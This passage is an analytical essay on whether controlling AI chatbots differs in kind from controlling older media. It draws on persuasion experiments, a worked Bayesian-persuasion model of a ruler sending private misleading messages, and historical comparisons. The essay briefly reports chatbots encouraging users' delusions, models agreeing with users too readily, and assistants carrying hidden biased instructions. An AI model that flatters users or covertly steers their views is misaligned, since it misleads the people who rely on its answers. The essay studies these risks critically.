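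In a study by Shaw and Nave, participants solving puzzles could consult an AI assistant that sometimes gave wrong answers. They did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, because many of them didn't check. People who trusted AI more and people who enjoyed hard thinking less were the most likely to accept its answers without checking. Participants checked more when they were paid for correct answers and got feedback on their mistakes, so whether people check depends partly on what is at stake.

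Wharton Executive Education (2026), from the business school where both researchers work, describes System 3 as having as much influence on today's decisions as intuition and deliberation. An experiment with short puzzles can't support a claim that broad. Accepting an answer without checking can also be sensible if the tool is almost always right and a mistake would do little harm, as with a calculator. The puzzles also don't involve politics, and someone who accepts a model's arithmetic may still object when its answer contradicts their view of the president.

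The result matters more for questions that don't look political. A person who asks a chatbot to summarise a new law, or to explain why prices rose, may have no opinion to compare with the answer. If they never check the answer, whoever controls the model can influence their conclusion without having to argue for it.

People may also misjudge how much of a decision was their own. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* tested whether students took credit for good results and blamed the AI's advice for bad ones. On an index of this tendency, students who used ChatGPT freely averaged 0.42, while those who also had to stop and reflect averaged 0.21.

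### Writing that becomes more alike

Even if a model changes nobody's opinion on any issue, it could make people's writing more alike. The evidence comes from small experiments. In one, summarised in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, 118 people from India and the United States wrote about subjects from their own cultures, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians.

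A hidden instruction can also bring a stereotype into a user's own work. *Contaminated Collaboration* had 123 people write career plans for pairs of imaginary students who differed only in gender. Those whose assistant had a gender bias suggested more stereotypical occupations. Both experiments measured what people wrote with an assistant's help, so neither shows that their thinking became narrower or that they kept writing this way without it.

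An American model may push an Indian writer who uses it towards its style, even though nobody intended this. A ruler who wanted one official way of describing events could use the same effect deliberately, but the experiments don't show how well that would work.

### Comparisons with older media

The closest comparison is with political advertising. Bailey and Torres (2025) note in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. But this compares the voters who moved most with an average for advertisements, and a six-minute conversation takes much more attention than a typical advertisement.

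Votes are a fairer measure than points on a preference scale. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point. In the American experiment, people were 2.1 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris after talking to a chatbot that supported her, and 1.4 points more likely to say they would vote for Trump after talking to one that supported him. These effects are larger than the estimate for advertising, but they are based on what people said they would do minutes after a conversation, not on how they voted. David Rand, who worked on both of the large persuasion studies, told Scientific American that the shift of a couple of points in candidate preference was "not a huge effect".

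Comparisons with broadcasting are much less reliable. West German television raised East Germans' agreement with statements of loyalty by 6 to 9 percent of the length of the scale, and the biased writing assistant moved opinions by about 12 percent. The larger figure doesn't show that the assistant was more powerful, because the two studies measured opinion under different conditions. The East Germans had been watching for years, and the survey measured how they felt about their government in ordinary life. The writers answered within minutes of finishing an essay.

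The studies of radio in Germany and Rwanda measured votes and prosecutions across whole communities, including people who had heard the broadcasts only second-hand. The chatbot experiments measured changes of opinion on a 100-point scale, which can't be converted into votes or prosecutions. They also asked people mainly about their own opinions, not about what they expected their neighbours to do. On Kuran's account, those expectations can turn private discontent into a revolt.

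## Whether control of AI differs in kind from control of the media

A chatbot might change people's opinions no more than a radio station does and still give its controller a new kind of power, if people could not notice its influence or discuss it with one another. Several writers think that AI works this way. Their argument has four premises:

1. People increasingly reason with an AI model instead of only looking things up.
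2. Whoever controls the model can shape how it frames a question, which evidence it presents and how it words a conclusion.
3. The model does this in private, and differently for each person.
4. Users therefore cannot compare the answers they receive, so they do not notice the control.

Some writers argue that controlling an AI model differs in kind from controlling a press, a radio station or a website, because a model can give each user a different answer, while everyone who bought a censored newspaper saw the same page. These writers stress different premises, some much better supported than others.

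### Do people reason with models?

People use AI models a great deal to find things out. The journalist Jerusalem Demsas reports in The Argument that ChatGPT has roughly 900 million weekly users. She also cites a Pew Research Center study of Google searches from March 2025, in which people were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared above the results. They stopped browsing 26 percent of the time when there was a summary, compared with 16 percent when there was not. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews cites an internal OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use was asking questions, rather than producing writing or completing tasks.

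A search for Thomas Jefferson returns 40,000 results to sort through, while a chatbot gives one authoritative answer, according to the podcast *AI and the Future of Finding Information* (2026). The model does the sorting that used to be part of the reader's thinking. But someone who reads a two-line summary of a refund policy hands over very little judgement. Reason's *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (2025) puts AI's share of people's waking hours at about one fifth. That figure is the essay's own, and the essay counts inbox sorting and song recommendations as things AI does for us.

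The experiments in which people accepted a wrong answer without checking it are better evidence for the first premise, though they used puzzles instead of political questions.

### What a controller can shape

George Orwell thought that expensive, hard-to-make weapons such as tanks suit despots, while weapons such as muskets are democratic. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) of the American Civil Liberties Union applies this distinction to language models. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he thought it looked like a tank. He warns that if a few companies control the models everyone uses, they could filter what people learn, in a subtler version of China's Great Firewall. They could add a bias or choose which existing biases to correct. The second method would be very hard to prove, because nobody would have to give an order. By 2025, Stanley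 was more hopeful, since more companies could build models and some useful ones ran on ordinary computers.

Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, states the premise more strongly. He argues that whoever controls AI controls how it frames questions, which answers it highlights and which trade-offs it hides, so AI affects people's ability to judge, not just what they read. He puts the probability that AI will, on balance, help democracy at "effectively zero" and warns that people could become "functional zombies". He gives no evidence for such extreme predictions. He also exempts open-source models and tools that users can modify, which suggests that the danger comes largely from how companies design and own AI.

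Comparing models with social media platforms, Liu and colleagues note that a model's refusals are private and extend to ordinary tasks such as translation. They also note that a platform removes items, whereas a model restricts requests. A trained refusal therefore covers many wordings of a question that nobody has thought of yet, although a user can sometimes find one that gets through.

Liu and colleagues add that a restriction in a model's weights goes abroad with every copy, while earlier regulators could bind only companies in their own territory. This slightly overstates the difference, because the Roman Index applied to Catholics in many countries, at least where their rulers accepted it. Liu and colleagues also suggest that models refuse more broadly than human censors do because a model can inherit the list of sensitive subjects without the people who decided when to be lenient.

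### Intimacy and the loss of shared experience

The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in an April 2023 essay for *The Economist* that intimacy is an exceptionally effective political weapon and that AI could now form close relationships with millions of people. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, he argued that presses and radios could only spread ideas that people had produced, whereas AI can produce ideas and make decisions itself.

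Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, makes a more careful case based on nudges. A nudge changes how people see a choice without removing any of the options. For instance, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. Some supporters hope that AI will tailor nudges to each person.

Koralus objects that it is hard for a community to hold anyone responsible for personalized nudges. If one person sees a health warning on a sugary drink and another does not, they have no shared experience to argue about. A general notice that an AI system "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be of little use, much like a cookie banner. The nudges could also affect any kind of decision, since people may consult the same system about food, work, money and politics.

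He then makes two arguments that do not depend on secrecy. People partly discover what they value by making decisions, so a model involved in most of their decisions could influence the standards they later use to judge it. Societies also learn from many people trying different things, as in markets and science. If everyone uses a system with the same built-in picture of the world, few people will test the options it rules out. Reason's essay describes a hypothetical child whose asthma would improve with an unusual treatment, but whose parents never hear of it because the AI shows only approved ones.

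The argument about standards is probably the strongest reason to call AI control a difference in kind, because such control would weaken people's ability to object even after they learned of it. The argument is also the hardest to test, and Koralus reports no experiment. He does not claim that central control is inevitable, and he proposes systems that ask users questions and help them think. The Reason essay, which credits him as a co-author, states that "The goal hasn't changed; the method has" and places AI in an old pattern of censorship.

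### How private messages can win a majority

Economic theory helps make the value of intimacy precise. In 2011 Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published a theory of how far someone can influence rational people by choosing what information to release, known as Bayesian persuasion. Itai Arieli and Yakov Babichenko (2019) extended it to a sender who can give each person a different private message.

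Suppose three citizens each think their regime has a 0.3 probability of being good, and each will back it if that probability reaches 0.5. The ruler needs the backing of two of them, and can design a source of information that sends either a favourable or an unfavourable message. With no information, nobody backs the regime. If the source is always accurate, the regime gets enough backing 30 percent of the time.

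The ruler can do better by mixing truth with lies. A public source sends the favourable message whenever the regime is good, and with probability *q* when it is bad. After a favourable message, the citizens believe that the regime is good with probability

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

This is at least 0.5 as long as *q* is no more than 3/7. The ruler sets *q* to 3/7 and wins with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

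*Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) gives the general method for public messages, called concavification. The graph of the ruler's chance of winning is at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. Concavification means drawing the lowest curve that lies on or above this graph and never bends upwards. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so its height at a belief of 0.3 is 0.6.

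Now let the ruler send a separate message to each citizen. The decision each citizen makes depends only on the probabilities of that citizen's own message, as *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) explains. When the regime is bad, the ruler can therefore lie to any one citizen at most 3/7 of the time. But the ruler needs only two supporters. With probability *x*, the source picks two citizens at random, sends them the favourable message and tells the third the truth. Otherwise it tells all three the truth. Each citizen then receives a lie with probability 2*x*/3, which must equal 3/7, so *x* is 9/14. The ruler wins with probability

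0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.75.

For an odd number of citizens *n*, the same reasoning gives 0.3 + 0.6 × *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Citizens | Best public message wins | Best private messages win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 11 | 60% | 85% |
| 101 | 60% | 89.4% |
| Very many | 60% | Nearly 90% |

Each citizen is as hard to fool in private as in public, and backs the regime 60 percent of the time under either plan. The ruler needs to convince only two of the three citizens, but a public lie convinces all three. Private lies convince only two, so the ruler can tell them more often.

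The ruler gains by deciding who hears what. This gain doesn't depend on fitting an argument to someone's personality, because the three citizens are identical. The experiments that found little benefit from tailoring tested whether a personal argument persuades better, so they don't count against this result.

### Where the example stops working

*Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) makes the standard assumptions that everyone starts with the same belief and that the sender is bound to a rule for choosing messages. Without such a rule, the ruler would always send the favourable message, so the citizens would ignore it and nobody would back the regime. A trained model is a bit like a fixed rule, because it keeps answering as its developer trained it to. But chatbot users, unlike the citizens in the example, usually don't know the rule, and a company can change a model without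 telling them.

The private plan also works only if the citizens don't tell each other what messages they received. An unfavourable message appears only when the regime is bad, so a single one reveals the truth. If all three citizens talked, the ruler would win only 30 percent of the time, half as often as with the public message. In a very large population, a person who had received a lie and asked five random acquaintances would have about a 97 percent chance of finding someone with a different message. The ruler could avoid this by sending the same message to a whole circle of friends, but would need to know who talks to whom, which takes a lot of information about people's lives.

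Even silent citizens could see through the plan if they cared about the result and considered when their support would matter. When the regime is good, all three back it, so no single citizen can change the outcome. When it is bad and the ruler lies, exactly two back it, and either could stop it by refusing. A citizen whose support is decisive can therefore conclude that the regime is bad. Few people reason this way about politics, but the calculation assumes that nobody does.

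The gain from private messages depends on how much support the ruler needs. If the ruler needs a share *s* of a very large population, and *s* is more than 3/7, the ruler wins with probability 0.3 + 0.3/*s* by sending the best private messages. In Kuran's example of a tipping point, open opposition by a fifth of society could start a revolution, so a ruler would need the support of the other four fifths. With private messages, the ruler would then win 67.5 percent of the time. A ruler who needed everyone's support would win 60 percent of the time, the same as with a public message.

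*Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) shows more generally that one public message does as well as any set of private ones if each extra supporter is worth more to the sender than the last. This condition may often hold for a dictator who wants people to see how many others are loyal. Unlike a private chat, a parade or a national broadcast can show them this.

### Models as another cultural technology

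Many critics accept that AI gives its controllers power but deny that this power is new. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues against thinking of models as intelligent agents. It compares them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others know. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's four authors, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another.

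On this view, people have lived with the second premise for centuries. A market price compresses a lot of information into one number, and a government's statistics put people into categories they did not choose. Such summaries leave things out, sometimes with serious results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. Societies responded to the faults of earlier technologies with editors, peer review, libel law and financial regulators, though only after people had fought for them. Farrell and colleagues expect models to need similar institutions, and they worry about the concentrated ownership of AI.

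In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi cite Harari's earlier warning about authoritarian mind control as an example of the speculation that AI has inspired. They also note that markets and bureaucracies have already replaced many older, more intimate ways of organising life.

This is a good reply to Harari's claim that AI matters because it is an agent, but a weaker one to Koralus. Koralus's argument requires only that the model's owner has aims, whether or not the model does. A census form also differs from an AI model because every household gets the same form and nobody rewrites it after each answer.

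As part of their case, Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that AI systems were very far from human abilities such as revising their picture of the world and forming new goals, a claim that is now dated. By September 2026, Simon (2026) was describing, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, models doing things that people had long expected to be decades away. But the comparison with print does not depend on models being weak, since a very capable technology can also standardise what people read.

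Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, sees generative AI as the next step after search engines and social media, and wants governments to regulate it as part of the media. But he also expects personalised AI to isolate people from public debate more than social media did. A writer can thus accept most of the third premise and still deny that AI breaks with the past. Social media feeds are also personalised and viewed alone, but they mostly select posts that a reader can find elsewhere, whereas a chatbot's answer can't be found elsewhere.

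*Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025) compares the Church's treatment of Galileo with content moderation by technology companies, and the result is similarly mixed. They find that both involve central gatekeeping and the exclusion of marginal voices, but that control today is much faster and reaches further. They also find that people now rely on AI systems they don't trust. Their modern case is platforms removing posts, however, so it offers little evidence about the answers AI systems give people in private.

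### A pull towards expert opinion

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks AI will mostly move people in a direction its owners did not choose. He argues that social media weakened experts by giving everyone a platform, but that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion", in a passage quoted in Roper's (2026) *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*. Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus* links his essay to Walter Lippmann, who proposed a century ago that expert bureaus should collect facts and explain them to the public. Williams accepts that expert opinion is often biased or wrong, and that people's views may become less varied.

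Demsas reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how companies make models. Newspapers, Wikipedia and academic publishers make up a far larger share of the training text than of the internet, and later training teaches models to respect mainstream experts. The leading companies also recruit from the same few thousand researchers. She argues that ChatGPT's errors usually lean towards conventional opinion. Her colleague Kelsey Piper asked an OpenAI model, a Claude model and a DeepSeek model the same 15 questions and found that they tended to express liberal, secular values, even in languages whose speakers mostly don't share them.

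She compares this with print, which also centralised culture. Printing helped London's English to displace other varieties and made it easier for the state to watch what people wrote. Demsas accepts that a user can get a model to argue for almost any position. She replies that printed books also contradicted one another, even while a few institutions controlled what was printed.

Matthews gives an example of a model contradicting its owner's supporters. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok whether she had tried to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives on the site. Matthews says that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers. He argues that models behave much the same for everyone until a user gives them context.

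If that is right, the third premise is mostly false, and people who compared their answers would usually find that they matched. They could notice a slant together, but they would all receive the same one. Matthews compares models with American network news in the mid-1960s, when 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts. The newscasts gave the country a shared but limited picture of events. In 1961 CBS dismissed the reporter Howard K. Smith for speaking in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against racial segregation on buses.

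A model's general outlook is harder to change than its answers on selected subjects. Musk struggled to change Grok's outlook, but Chinese companies have had little trouble making models refuse or give the official line on certain topics. A company that wants to reverse a model's politics has to work against most of the model's training data. Restricting a list of topics leaves the rest of the model alone, and is enough for a ruler who fears protest. AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus* covers Williams's response to the worry about deliberate bias, which is that companies have commercial reasons to keep their models accurate. This argument is weaker where a company can lose its licence for an accurate answer.

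The evidence about ordinary users is still thin, and Kotran (2026) answers the question in his title, *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, with "Definitely maybe". Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) describes an analysis of data from an American survey, the Cooperative Election Study, that supports the idea that AI promotes expert opinion. It also mentions reports of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to encourage people's delusions. Matthews has the same doubt about his own theory, because models can agree with their users too readily. This would distort information for individual users, but not in a way that a ruler had chosen.

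### Priests, teachers and informers

Rulers and churches had intimate forms of control long before computers. In 1215 the Catholic Church required adults to confess to a priest at least once a year. The priest heard each person alone, judged their conduct by the Church's rules and often knew their family. In 1559, the year of the first Roman Index, the Inquisition told confessors to ask about forbidden books and to withhold absolution from people who kept them. Confession met most of the four premises, since it was private, varied from person to person and influenced how people reasoned about their lives.

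Confession differed from AI in important ways. People knew that the priest spoke for the Church. Each priest could hear only so many people, and some were much stricter than others. Priests also had to keep confessions secret, which made it hard for bishops to check what a priest had advised. A company that runs a chatbot can record every exchange and change the model for all its users at once.

Joseph de Weck also compares AI to a priest, in an essay that e-mc2.gr republished as *Our king, our priest, our feudal lord*. He argues that following a model's advice is a kind of faith, because nobody can verify its reasoning. But users can often test the advice itself, by checking a model's arithmetic or reading the law it summarised. They could not test a priest's ruling about the afterlife.

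State schools reach more people than confession did. Teachers spend years framing questions, choosing evidence and correcting how young pupils word their conclusions, and the effects can last. China introduced new high-school politics textbooks province by province between 2004 and 2010, and the economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues later surveyed students who had used the old and new versions. Those taught from the new books viewed China's government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets. A school textbook is at least public, so parents and researchers can read it and see what the government changed.

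The East German secret police controlled people in a personal and hidden way. From the 1970s they damaged some dissidents' careers and friendships so that the victims would lose confidence without knowing who was responsible. Officers tailored this to each person's weaknesses. By 1989 the force had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people.

These examples show that intimacy alone is not new, but they also support the claim that the need for human labour limited it. Confession and schooling reached whole populations only because the Church and the state employed many priests and teachers, who did not always obey. The most secret methods reached relatively few people.

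### How a private answer can help the user

Privacy can also work against a ruler. Someone afraid to ask a neighbour about a banned protest may ask a model, which can translate a foreign report or explain what an official statement leaves out. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their own earlier statements, which is mostly done by journalists today because it takes time and skill.

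Page's bad scenario is closer to the two-way television screens in Orwell's *1984*, which let the government watch viewers. Neighbours can't see a person's conversation with an online chatbot, but the company that runs the chatbot can. A model on the user's own computer is much more private, although any bias in its weights remains.

Reason's essay proposes ways to make answers easier to compare, including public debates between models and a tamper-proof record of every answer a model gives. Side-by-side comparison would weaken the fourth premise, and so would a complete public record. But many answers reveal what the user asked, so the record could also help the police find people with forbidden interests.

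### Kind or degree

If controlling AI only lets controllers do what they did before, but faster, more cheaply or to more people, it differs from control of the media in degree. It differs in kind only if something that used to expose or limit control stops working. With earlier media, people could usually compare copies, find an uncensored version elsewhere or ask others what they had heard.

Most of the AI controls that researchers have documented still let people compare a model's answers. If a model gives everyone the same refusal or applies the same hidden instruction to every conversation, auditors can ask it questions and publish the pattern. These controls differ from older censorship in degree, but the difference is large because one decision reaches so many people and tasks. The move from scribes to printing was also a large change in degree, since presses produced the same kind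 of object much faster.

A model that secretly gave people different political answers, based on months of conversation with each, would come much closer to a difference in kind. Two users who compared answers could not easily tell whether they differed because of what each had asked or because the model's owner had planned it. Most audits would also miss the practice. Nobody has yet shown that a government or company does this.

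Those who claim a difference in kind therefore need evidence of such steering, or at least that it would work on people who talk to one another. An experiment could give volunteers assistants with opposite slants for six months and encourage only some of them to discuss the answers. If discussion removed most of the effect, this old remedy for propaganda would still work on AI. If people's opinions kept shifting despite discussion and they also became less able to recognise a one-sided answer, that would support Koralus's fear about the standards people use to judge. The study would need consent and careful limits, and warning the volunteers about the slant might change the result.

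Those who see control of AI as a continuation of control of the media need more evidence than Musk's failure with Grok. They need to show that the pull towards expert opinion can withstand a patient government with legal power over every approved model, and that people in such a country still have other sources to compare the answers with. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A slanted model may do both in one answer by giving true, checkable reasons for one side and leaving out the other, so that a user can inspect every reason and still not know what is missing.
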